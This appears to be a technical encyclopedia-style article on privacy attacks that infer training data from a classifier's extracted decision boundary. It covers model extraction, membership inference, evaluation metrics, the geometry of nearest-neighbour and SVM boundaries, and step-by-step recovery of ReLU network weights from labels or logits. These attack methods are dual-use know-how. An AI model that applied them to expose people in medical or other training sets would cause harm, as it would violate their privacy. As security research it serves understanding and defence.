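# Inferring Training Data from a Model's Extracted Decision Boundary

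## Classifiers, their decision boundaries and the attacks on them

Inferring training data from an extracted decision boundary is a privacy attack on machine-learning classifiers. The attacker can only send inputs to someone else's trained model, called the victim model, and read its outputs. The attacker uses these outputs to build a copy of the model, then examines the copy for traces of the original training examples. The attack combines model extraction with attacks such as membership inference, which reveal information about the people or things in the training set.

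### From input to label

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for instance chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A neural network does this by turning the input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to one. For a class i with logit z_i, the score is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Logits of 2.0 for pneumonia and 0.75 for no pneumonia give scores of 0.78 and 0.22. The user might then read "a 78% chance of pneumonia", an example from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). The class with the highest score is the predicted label. If an interface returns only this label, the output is called a hard label.

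Developers train a network on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, step by step to reduce the loss. The loss is a penalty that grows as the score for the correct class falls. Because training lowers the loss on those examples, the network tends to give them slightly higher confidence than it gives new ones. Attacks that read confidence scores exploit this gap.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. For example, a classifier might have only two inputs, a patient's age and the level of some protein in the blood. Each patient is then a point on a sheet of paper, with age running across and protein level running up. The classifier labels every spot on the sheet "ill" or "healthy", and the boundary is the line between the two regions, where the two logits are equal. A linear classifier has a straight boundary, while a neural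 network's can bend, fold or enclose separate regions. A classifier for images of 64 by 64 grey pixels has 4,096 inputs, so its boundary is a surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the idea is the same. A patient's boundary distance is the length of the shortest move that takes their point across the line. This distance matters for privacy because training examples tend to lie further from the boundary than other examples, as *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports.

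### Three goals for a copy

In model extraction, the attacker usually sends the victim model a batch of inputs, records its outputs and trains a new model on the resulting pairs. How good the copy must be depends on its purpose. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini et al., 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and needs a model that does the same job. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants to study this particular victim, including its mistakes and oddities, to prepare a further attack on its security or on the privacy of its training data.

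These motives lead to different targets:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct label. The victim's own answer does not enter into it.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which copy and victim give the same label, right or wrong. It is always relative to some distribution of inputs, such as ordinary patients or deliberately altered images.
- Functional equivalence is the limit of fidelity: copy and victim agree on every possible input, including inputs that no real user would send.

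*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference with a drawing of red crosses and blue dots. A blue line marks the victim's boundary, which misclassifies two crosses and two dots. A green line runs close to the blue one and classifies every point the same way, errors included. An orange line classifies those four points correctly. The thief prefers the orange line because it is more accurate than the victim's. The attacker on reconnaissance prefers the green line. Only an exact copy of the blue line would be functionally equivalent to the victim.

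The green line also shows a limit of fidelity as a measure. It agrees with the victim on every point in the drawing, so its measured fidelity is 100%, but it follows a different path from the blue line. The victim and the copy give different labels to any input between the two lines, and an input's distance to the green line is not quite its distance to the blue one. High fidelity is therefore encouraging but not sufficient for an attack that depends on these distances.

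An attacker might want the victim's own weights, which is more than functional equivalence. Queries cannot guarantee recovering them because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit, along with its bias (the constant added to its input), and halving those leading out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer. Queries can therefore reveal at most the family of equivalent networks to which the victim belongs.

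### Membership and reconstruction

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger draws a training set and trains a model on it, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from that set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and draw more examples from the source before guessing which kind it was given. The attacker therefore already has the example and learns one bit about it.

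That one bit can do harm. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator, describes a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. An attacker who already has some data about a person and establishes that the person was in the training set learns that they attended one of the hospitals during the period of data collection. The harm depends on whose data the model was trained on. Membership may be harmless if the training set covers the general population, but it reveals a diagnosis if the set contains only patients with HIV or dementia. Knolle and colleagues cite an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Showing that someone's record helped to train this model reveals that the person has cancer.

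Reconstruction produces training examples that the attacker did not already have. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of such attacks, reserves the term for recovering the whole training set, while the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also applies it to recovering private information about an individual record. The review describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, and the search is much harder. In principle, an attacker could reconstruct a training set by testing every possible image for membership, but there are far too many images to try and no membership test is perfect.

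When reconstruction succeeds, the model's owner has in effect published the record. Reconstructing a hospital record would disclose its contents, whereas membership inference would disclose only that the record was in the training data. The ICO describes an attack on a face-recognition system in which attackers submitted random faces and used the returned names and confidence scores to produce pictures that human reviewers could match to the right person with 95% accuracy. This was model inversion, which NIST treats somewhat cautiously because it recovers a typical representative of a class, not an actual training example. That distinction matters little in face recognition, where each class is one person, but a typical "pneumonia" image recovered from a pneumonia classifier identifies nobody.

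### Attacking through a copy

An attacker can follow extraction with membership inference. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, notes that extraction itself violates the model's confidentiality rather than anyone's privacy, but that the copied model can serve later attacks that do violate privacy. NIST also says extraction is often a step towards something else.

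*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) applies this sequence to a victim that returns only hard labels. The attacker first uses a fixed number of queries to train a copy of the victim. For each person of interest, the attacker then measures how far the person's record lies from the copy's decision boundary, compares that distance with a threshold and declares the person a member or a non-member. The attacker can inspect the copy's weights and query it without limit, and the victim's operator sees none of this activity because the victim receives no further queries.

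Attacking an extracted copy of the model can save queries to the victim. According to Oksuz and colleagues, earlier label-only attacks may need thousands of queries to the victim for a single record, which is slow, costs money and may attract attention. Extraction requires its queries at the start, and *XposedMIA* (2026) puts the number at up to a million for the strongest configurations of the method. If a direct attack took 2,000 queries per record, a million queries would be enough to attack 500 records directly. An attacker with a list of 50,000 names would therefore do better to build the copy, unless only one of them was a target, in which case querying the victim directly would take fewer queries.

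The sequence rests on two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that the victim's boundary carries information about individual training examples. The second is that the copy preserves this information, even though it was trained on other inputs and the original examples could influence it only through the victim's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues observe that membership inference benefits when a copy closely reproduces the victim's confidence, but a copy made from labels alone is trained without those confidences.

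### How researchers measure success

Fidelity is the main metric for the copy, and attack accuracy is the simplest one for membership inference. Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members, so random guessing scores 50%.

Most attacks compute a score for each record and classify records that score above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack classifies as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds, and the area under the curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0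 is perfect separation.

Accuracy and AUC can hide an attack's ability to identify a few members with certainty. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, illustrated here with 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members. Attack A is always right about a known group of 200 people, half of them members, and guesses at random for the other 199,800. On average, it makes 200 plus 99,900 correct guesses, or 100,100. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, which gives the same total. Both attacks therefore have an accuracy of 50.05% and an AUC barely above one half, but attack A identifies 100 members with certainty, while none of attack B's guesses is reliable. If each attack is allowed one false positive among the 100,000 non-members, attack A still identifies about 100 members and attack B identifies about one.

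The opposite error occurs with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and ran a standard attack that calls a photograph a member if its loss is low. The attack's overall accuracy of 60% overstated how well it could identify members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It could reliably identify only non-members, and was right every time among the 1% of photographs with the highest loss.

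For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats this as the convention and gives the AUC only as a supplement. Low false-positive rates matter even more outside the laboratory, where members are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million were in a training set. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly label about 10,000 people as members, ten times the number of real members.

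Even this stricter measure is calculated over everyone at once. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of patients for each of seven medical datasets to calculate an AUC for each patient. Some patients were almost perfectly identifiable on datasets where the pooled result was close to guessing, and the pooled true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 did not identify them either. A weak average therefore cannot show that a model is safe for everyone in its training set, and a single accuracy figure reported as the result for an extracted copy does not show who, if anyone, is exposed.

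### Labels, scores and weights

What an attack achieves depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Jagielski and colleagues list five kinds of output an interface may return: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. A coarser division is usually enough for questions about training data.

At the lowest level, the attacker sees only hard labels and can learn only the decision boundary, since a label shows just which side of it an input falls on. Withholding scores is a common defence, but it is not enough on its own. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that attacks using only labels performed nearly as well after a defence disguised the victim's scores as they had before.

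The next level adds confidence scores or logits, which indicate how certain each answer is. The most widely used membership attacks work at this level.

At the highest level of access, the attacker has the victim's weights, as when a company gives customers a whole model to run on their own machines. Security researchers call this white-box access, and they call it black-box access when the attacker can only send queries. The ICO's definition of a white-box attacker excludes knowledge of the training data, but NIST's includes it, which would leave the attacker nothing to infer.

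An attack that succeeds with labels alone also succeeds with scores or weights, because the attacker can ignore the extra information. The reverse does not hold, but extraction makes it easy to assume it does, because an attacker who builds a copy has its weights and can run any white-box attack on it. Those weights came from the attacker's own training run, so a result that depends on the victim's true weights carries over to the copy only if extraction recovered the victim's weights or something equivalent to them.

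## What a decision boundary fixes and what it leaves open

An attack through a label-only copy assumes that the victim's decision boundary carries information about individual training examples. One can examine this assumption without an experiment by working out which confidence scores and which training sets are compatible with a given boundary. The answer for confidence scores is the same for nearly all classifiers, while the answer for training sets depends on how the classifier uses its examples.

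### The same labels with different confidence

A hard label shows only which logit is largest. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that adding the same affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) to all the logits, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, preserves every label. For this reason they judge a copy by its fidelity, and measure separately how well it recovers the victim's weights.

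Only the multiplication affects confidence. In the chest X-ray example, adding 10 to both logits multiplies every softmax term by exp(10), which cancels, so the score for pneumonia stays at 0.78. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.92. An attacker who had only the labels, even for every possible X-ray, could not distinguish the original classifier from the doubled one. The labels also stay the same if the multiplier varies from input to input, as long as it is positive, so labels alone do not establish which of two X-rays receives the higher confidence.

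In a simple model, the boundary fixes more than this. Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, with a list of weights w and a constant b. Its confidence that an input x is in the positive class is σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and its boundary is the line where w·x + b = 0. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* gives the distance from x to that line as (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

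If w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and x = (1, 2), then w·x + b = 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.2. The length of w is 1, so the distance from x to the boundary is also 1.2. The confidence is σ(1.2) = 0.77. Tripling w and b leaves the boundary where it was. The sum and ‖w‖ both triple, so the distance is still 3.6/3 = 1.2, but the confidence rises to σ(3.6) = 0.97.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* concludes from the formula that the distance gives the same information as the confidence. That is true only if the attacker knows ‖w‖. An attacker who doesn't know it still learns that the further an input lies from the boundary, the higher the confidence in its predicted label. Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) draw the same conclusion in *LDL*, which proposes a defense against label-only attacks. Knowing this order is enough for many attacks, because the 10% of records furthest from the boundary are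 also the 10% with the highest confidence. To find ‖w‖, the attacker would need only one true score for an input away from the boundary. For example, a score of 0.77 corresponds to a sum of 1.2, so if the distance is also 1.2, ‖w‖ must be 1, and the attacker can calculate every other score from its distance.

The scale of w and b, which the boundary leaves open, can reflect the training run. If a line separates the training examples perfectly, multiplying w and b by any number above one lowers the loss on all of them. The final scale then depends on how long training lasted and on any penalty for large weights, neither of which can be read from the boundary.

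In a neural network, ordering inputs by their distance from the boundary can also fail to order them by confidence. For example, one ReLU unit is enough to build a single-input classifier whose logit difference is x when x is positive and 3x when x is negative. The inputs 1 and −1 are both at distance 1 from the boundary at 0, but the confidence is 0.73 at 1 and 0.95 at −1. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* argues that distance should still track confidence in deep networks because they are close to linear near the data. Only measurements on trained networks can show how far this holds.

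### What scores and copies add

The label is the class with the highest score, so the victim's scores for every possible input determine all its labels. The scores are therefore at least as informative about the training set as the labels. Let T be the training set, S all the victim's scores and L all its labels. Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No calculation on S can add information about T (the data-processing inequality), and L is a function of S, so I(T; L) ≤ I(T; S).

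The inequality also applies to copies. An attacker who trains a copy on the victim's labels also uses their own data and random choices made during training, but only the labels can add to what the attacker knows about T. Even an exact copy of the boundary therefore contains no information about the training set that unlimited label queries to the victim would not provide.

A copy does make the information much easier to use. To measure a boundary distance on the victim, a label-only attacker starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the example, querying the victim at each step. On a copy, the attacker can search for the nearest input with a different label using gradients, which show how the logits respond to a small change in each input feature. This search needs no further queries to the victim, and on an exact copy it approximates the same distance.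 The copy also returns confidence scores, but the victim's labels did not determine them. In the logistic example, every exact copy that is itself a logistic regression has weights in the direction (0.6, 0.8), but its confidence could be 0.77 or 0.97, depending on how the attacker trained it.

The inequality limits the best possible attack, but a particular score-based attack can still do worse than a label-only one. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* reports three such cases. In the first, label-only attacks bypassed defences that disguise the scores. In the second, the models were trained on rotated or shifted versions of their images, and earlier attacks did not query those versions. In the third, the label-only attack combined several signals, and the researchers did not test a score-based attack that did the same.

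The usual score attack also uses far less than complete score access, since it reads the victim's output at one point, while the boundary describes the region around that point. A second logistic model shows that neither kind of information contains the other. With w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −3.2, the input (1, 2) again gives a sum of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.77, but ‖w‖ is now 2, so the boundary distance is only 0.6. An attacker who measures distance can distinguish this model from the original, but one who reads a single score cannot. The model with tripled weights differs from the original in its score but not in its distance, so only the score attacker can detect that change. The inequality therefore gives no reason to expect a one-point score attack to beat an attack on the boundary.

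### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example, so the training examples directly determine its decision boundary. Each example has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs that are closer to it than to any other example. The wall between two neighbouring cells lies on the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining their examples. Eppstein (2021) explains in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* that the decision boundary consists only of the walls between cells with different labels. Eppstein calls an example relevant if removing it would change the label of some input, and proves that removing all the other examples at once changes no label.

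Suppose the classifier has one input, a blood measurement taken relative to a reference value. The training set contains ill patients at −5 and 0 and healthy patients at 4 and 10. The boundary is at 2, halfway between 0 and 4. *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (Rohrer and Weber, 2023) observes that in one dimension every boundary point is the midpoint between the nearest examples on either side. The patients at −5 and 10 are not relevant, because the boundary would stay at 2 without them. The boundary also does not fix the positions of the relevant pair, since patients at 1 and 3, or any other pair at equal distances on either side of 2, would give the same boundary.

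Further boundary points narrow the choice. If the label changes at 2 and again at 5, and each of the three intervals contains one example, the examples could be at 1, 3 and 7 or at 0, 4 and 6. Choosing the middle one determines the other two. Ash and Bolker (1985), in *Recognizing Dirichlet Tessellations*, prove that when each interval contains one example, the solutions on a line always form a family with one free number. An attacker who already had one of the records could then calculate the rest. If the middle interval contains two examples, the two boundary points no longer depend on the same example, so one record is not enough to calculate all the others.

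In the plane, the corners where walls meet fix much more. Ash and Bolker prove that a complete Voronoi diagram has only one possible set of examples if it has more than one corner and exactly three cells meet at every corner. The angles at such a corner determine the direction from it to the example in each cell, so the example lies where the lines from two of its cell's corners cross. Examples placed at random produce corners of this kind with probability one. *Recognizing Voronoi Diagrams with Linear Programming* (Hartvigsen, 1992) proves that in higher dimensions, the possible positions for the example in a cell are either a single point or the whole interior of a polyhedron.

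The calculation is also fast. Hernandez-Suarez (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Reconstruction of Voronoi Generators in Large Tessellations*, solves one set of linear equations for a cell and its neighbours, then finds the rest of the examples by reflecting known ones across the walls. On simulated diagrams of 10,000 cells, with an average of one example per unit of area, the typical error was about 10^-11. The diagrams had no noise, so this is little evidence of how well the method would work on a boundary that an attacker has only estimated.

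All of these methods need every wall, but the walls between cells of the same class can't be seen from a classifier's labels. Different datasets can therefore produce the same boundary. Suppose a classifier labels everything inside the square with corners (0, 0) and (4, 4) "ill" and everything outside "healthy". One ill patient at (1, 1) and four healthy patients at (−1, 1), (7, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 7) produce exactly this boundary. So do an ill patient at (2, 2) and healthy patients at (−2, 2), (6, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 6). In each dataset, the healthy patients are the mirror images of the ill one in the square's four sides. The same construction works for an ill patient anywhere inside the square.

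Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neural Circuits*, use this construction for convex shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. For an interior point a, its mirror image a′ in one face and any input x, the squared distance from x to a′ minus the squared distance from x to a equals 4·h(a)·h(x), where h is the distance from the face, positive on the inner side and negative on the outer. The difference is positive exactly when x is on the inner side, so inputs inside the shape are closest to a and inputs outside it are closer to one of the mirror images. They state their result for inputs made of zeros and ones, but the identity holds for any choice of a inside the shape. Two-class nearest-neighbour boundaries in any dimension can therefore fit infinitely many training sets.

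An attacker can't see the walls that would distinguish the two datasets for the square, because those walls have healthy cells on both sides. One of them leaves the corner (0, 4) at a different angle in each dataset. More classes make more walls visible. Wherever three classes meet at a corner, an attacker can apply Ash and Bolker's argument about directions. If every class has only one example, as in a face-recognition system that stores one photograph per person, the decision boundary is the complete Voronoi diagram.

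The attacker also has to know what kind of classifier produced the boundary. *Fitting Voronoi Diagrams to Planar Tesselations* (Aloupis, Pérez-Rosés et al., 2013) shows how to choose enough points that their Voronoi diagram includes every edge of a given straight-edged planar tessellation. A ReLU network with two inputs has a boundary made of straight pieces, so within a bounded area, a nearest-neighbour classifier could have the same boundary with stored points unrelated to the network's training data.

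Membership inference is much easier than reconstruction here, because the attacker starts with candidates. Rohrer and Weber prove that no two pairs of points share a perpendicular bisector if no three of the points lie on one line and no four on one circle. If the attacker's list of candidates satisfies this condition and includes the whole training set, each flat piece of an exactly known boundary matches only one pair on the list, and both records in that pair must be members. In the blood-measurement example, a list might contain −5, 0, 1, 2.5, 4 and 10. Only 0 and 4 have their midpoint at 2, so they were in the training set. The records at 1 and 2.5 were not, because they would have moved the boundary. The records at −5 and 10 may or may not have been in the training set.

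Real attackers can send only a finite number of queries, which limits what they can establish. *Cloning Voronoi Diagrams via Retroactive Data Structures* (Dickerson, Eppstein and Goodrich, 2010) studies points in the plane when each answer names the nearest one, which is more than a class label reveals. No finite number of such answers can establish the whole Voronoi diagram or even the number of points. Some disc always contains no query, and if six points are spaced evenly around its edge, adding a seventh at its centre would not change any of the answers. If each answer also includes the distance to the nearest point, at most 6n − 6 queries recover a diagram of n points exactly. Names alone still give a close approximation with few queries, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

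### Support vector machines

A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. In the simplest version, the boundary is a hyperplane w·x + b = 0, the counterpart of a straight line in any number of dimensions. Each example x_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1. Training finds the w and b that minimize ½‖w‖² while keeping y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, called the margin, is then 1/‖w‖.

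To solve this problem, one attaches a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to each condition and forms the expression

½‖w‖² − Σ α_i [y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1].

Setting the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives w = Σ α_i y_i x_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0. At the solution, each multiplier times its bracket must also equal zero. For an example beyond the margin, the bracket is positive, so the multiplier is zero and the example drops out of the sum for w. The examples with positive multipliers are the support vectors. If we delete any other example, the old w and b still satisfy all the conditions for a solution. The problem has only one solution, so the boundary does not move.

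Support vectors at (1.6, 1.3) and (0.4, −0.3), one from each class, give the line from the logistic example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and a margin of 1. If the training set also contained the input (1, 2) with a positive label, it would lie 1.2 from the line, beyond the margin, and deleting it would change nothing. Sliding both support vectors parallel to the line by the same amount, to (2.4, 0.7) and (1.2, −0.9), gives the same boundary. Moving them apart to (2.2, 2.1) and (−0.2, −1.1) also gives the same boundary, but halves w and b and doubles the margin. The distance to the support vectors therefore cannot be inferred from the boundary alone.

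Counting parameters shows that this ambiguity is general. A hyperplane in d dimensions is defined by d weights and a constant, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves it unchanged, so it has only d free parameters. A single example also has d numbers. For 64 by 64 greyscale images, the boundary therefore has 4,096 free parameters, while 100 support vectors contain 409,600 numbers. An attacker would need a good deal of other knowledge about the images to recover them from the boundary.

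Practical support vector machines usually allow some examples to violate the margin but penalize the violations. Examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary also become support vectors, with multipliers up to a fixed limit. A patient record that looks nothing like others with the same diagnosis can therefore influence the boundary even if it lies far away on the wrong side.

Curved boundaries come from replacing the product of two inputs with a kernel, a function k that measures their similarity. The classifier then computes Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b. With a Gaussian kernel, this is a sum of bumps, each centred on a support vector. The formula therefore keeps these training examples separate, whereas a linear model merges them into w. Anyone who has the formula can read the examples from it, as they can with kernel logistic regression. A label-only attacker sees only the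 inputs where the sum is zero, and these stay the same when every α_i and b are multiplied by the same positive number.

### Examples far from the boundary

In nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, some training examples have no effect on the decision boundary. If training with and without a given record, on otherwise identical data, produces the same boundary, then a membership inference attack that uses only the boundary behaves identically in both cases. Its true-positive rate for that record equals its false-positive rate, however many queries it makes. In a support vector machine, the parameters w and b are also the same in both cases, so even white-box access would not help.

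A large boundary distance is therefore not by itself evidence of membership. In the blood-measurement example, the patient at 10 lies 8 units from the boundary whether or not the training set includes them. The patient at 4 lies 2 units from the boundary on the healthy side, but without this patient in the training set, the boundary would move to 5, midway between 0 and 10, and the classifier would label them ill. An attack based on distance can succeed only where training on a record moves the boundary relative to that record.

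The number of relevant examples, meaning those that affect the boundary, depends on the number of inputs. Eppstein estimates, in a deliberately non-rigorous way, that n examples with d inputs include on the order of n^((d−1)/d) relevant ones if the data and the boundary are smooth enough. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 examples would include about 100 relevant ones with two inputs, 4,000 with ten and 9,100 with a hundred. The estimate is too rough to predict the number for any real dataset, but it suggests that two-dimensional drawings exaggerate how many examples are far enough from the boundary to have no effect on it.

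Whether an example affects the boundary also depends on the rest of the training set. If the developers delete the patient at 4, the patient at 10 affects the boundary. Distance from the boundary therefore does not protect a record the way differential privacy does, because differential privacy limits the influence of any one record regardless of the others.

In logistic regression, even examples far from the boundary influence w. Each training example pulls on w with a strength proportional to one minus the model's confidence in the correct label. This factor is 0.23 at a confidence of 0.77 and 0.03 at 0.97. It shrinks quickly with distance but never reaches zero, and it also appears in neural networks trained on the usual loss. Comparable margin equations link the weights of some networks to their margin examples, but an attacker who sees only labels does not have those weights. In models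 trained this way, a distant record can leave a trace in the boundary too small to detect at the precision an attacker can achieve.

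## How exactly a boundary can be recovered from queries

The more closely an attacker's copy follows the victim model's boundary, the fainter the traces of training examples the attacker can detect. An attacker can make a copy by training a new model on the victim's answers. This works even for very large networks, but the copy's boundary differs somewhat from the victim's. Calculating the victim's weights from its answers can give a nearly exact copy, but this has worked only on small networks when the answers are labels alone.

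### Copies made by training

Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried the classifier with ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained the copies on the confidence scores it returned. A copy trained on all of ImageNet reached 96% fidelity, measured over the five highest-scoring classes. The best copy trained on a tenth of ImageNet reached 88%.

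Simpler tasks take far fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, copies trained on 4,000 answers agreed with the victim on 87% of test images. Agreement rose to 94% with MixMatch, a technique that also trains on unlabelled images by guessing their labels. In both tests, however, the attacker already had the victim's training images and lacked only their labels. An attacker trying to discover those images would have to use different ones, so these results are optimistic for attacks on training data.

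More queries raise fidelity, but randomness in training limits how far it can rise. A network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same set of the victim's answers, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Even when they fixed both sources of randomness, leaving only small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic, the copies agreed on just 93.7% of test images. Agreement fell to 73.6% on images altered slightly to fool the victim, and to 65.7% on random pixels. Where two copies disagree, at least one label comes from that copy's training run rather than from the victim.

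The 93.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because any two classifiers that are each right about 90% of the time, as these were, must agree on at least 80% of images. The limit also depends on the task, since copies of a classifier for photographs of house numbers reached 97.6%. For attacks that infer training data, the result for altered images is more relevant than the one for ordinary images, because measuring boundary distance means altering an image until its label changes.

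Agreement was also highest on images typical of their class, so copies are least reliable on unusual examples, which can strongly influence the boundary. *LoMime* has the same problem because it trains its copy on the victim's labels.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect difficulty. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples needed to copy a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. The proof covers any learning algorithm that sees its data only through noisy averages, as the usual training methods do. Trained networks do not have random weights, so the proof does not settle how hard they are to copy.

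Exact copying can be hard for every method, including those that do no training. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network with 3k hidden units can output zero on all but one in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so nine hidden units can hide a feature in one of every 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker may have to try that many to find it. Checking that two networks agree on every input is NP-hard even when the weights of both are known, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. An efficient attack must therefore rely on the victim network not being one of these hard cases.

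### How bends in the boundary reveal weights

Attacks that calculate the weights of a ReLU network rely on the network being piecewise linear. Each hidden neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the network is an affine function of its input and its boundary is flat. The boundary can bend only where it crosses a surface on which some neuron switches, or where the pair of classes it separates changes.

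Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden neurons whose sums are x, y and −y. Suppose the logit for "healthy" exceeds the logit for "ill" by

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) − 1.

The second and third terms add up to |y|. Where x is negative, the boundary therefore consists of the two lines y = 1 and y = −1. Where x is positive, the boundary is |y| = 1 − x, so the two lines slope towards each other and meet at (1, 0). The neuron with sum x turns on or off at the line x = 0, and the boundary bends where it crosses that line, at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

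An attacker can find these bends from labels alone. The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them to find a point on the boundary. The attacker then finds a second boundary point nearby and follows the straight line through both points. The boundary bends where it leaves this line. In the example, an attacker moving right along y = 1 finds a bend at (0, 1).

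The attacker then measures the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, on each side of the bend. To do this, the attacker steps slightly off the boundary and finds how far to move along each input axis to get back. The normal is (0, 1) on the left and (1, 1) on the right. The difference between the two normals is (1, 0), the weights of the neuron that switched. But the attacker can learn only a normal's direction from labels, not its length. The second normal could also be written as (2, 2), which would make the difference (2, 1), so one bend is not enough to determine the neuron's weights.

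Two bends from the same neuron are enough to determine the line where it switches. The line through (0, 1) and (0, −1) is x = 0, so the neuron's weights must be a multiple of (1, 0) and its bias must be zero. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 inputs, the boundary and the switching surface each have 783 dimensions and meet in a piece with 782 dimensions. Two such pieces from one neuron usually determine its whole switching surface. The attacker does not know in advance which pieces come from the same neuron, but can test them in pairs, because two pieces from the same neuron span at most 783 dimensions, while two from different neurons usually span all 784.

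The weights could still be (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on which side the neuron is active on. On the inactive side, the normal is a combination of the other active neurons' weights. On the active side, it also includes this neuron's weights. The other neurons in the example have weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). The normal on the left, (0, 1), is a combination of these, but the normal on the right, (1, 1), is not, so the neuron is active on the right and its weights are (1, 0). The length of the weights does not matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.

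Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. The second layer's switching surfaces are bent in the original input space but flat in the space of the first layer's outputs, so the same method works again. The attacker repeats this for each layer up to the output.

### From logits to labels

Logits make extraction much easier, because their slope changes wherever a neuron switches on or off, whether or not the input is near the decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues used this to extract networks with one hidden layer. They varied an input along a straight line and looked for kinks in the logits. If a stretch of the line contains only one kink, the attacker can locate it to any precision with a handful of queries, by extending the straight segments on either side until they meet.

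For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the victim on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (MNIST). At 100,000 parameters, it disagreed on two. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and each error also distorted a bias that affects every input. The researchers then kept the recovered first layer, adjusted its biases by training and learned the last layer from data. This raised the largest size they could copy to 400,000 parameters, with 99.3% fidelity. The attack needs logits at full 64-bit precision and fails if the victim returns only labels.

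Cryptographers took up the problem because a ReLU network resembles a cipher, with secret weights in place of a secret key. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended logit-based extraction to networks with any number of hidden layers, but finding the signs took exponential time. Other researchers eliminated the exponential time in 2024, and another group demonstrated the whole attack on trained deep networks in 2026.

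Research on labels followed a few years later, and a 2024 attack also took exponential time to find the signs. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time attack, whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size. It finds a neuron's sign by following the boundary away from a bend in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This should happen sooner on the side where the first neuron is active, because its output changes only there. The rule holds only on average, so the attack takes a vote over about 100 bends for each neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 for each neuron in later layers.

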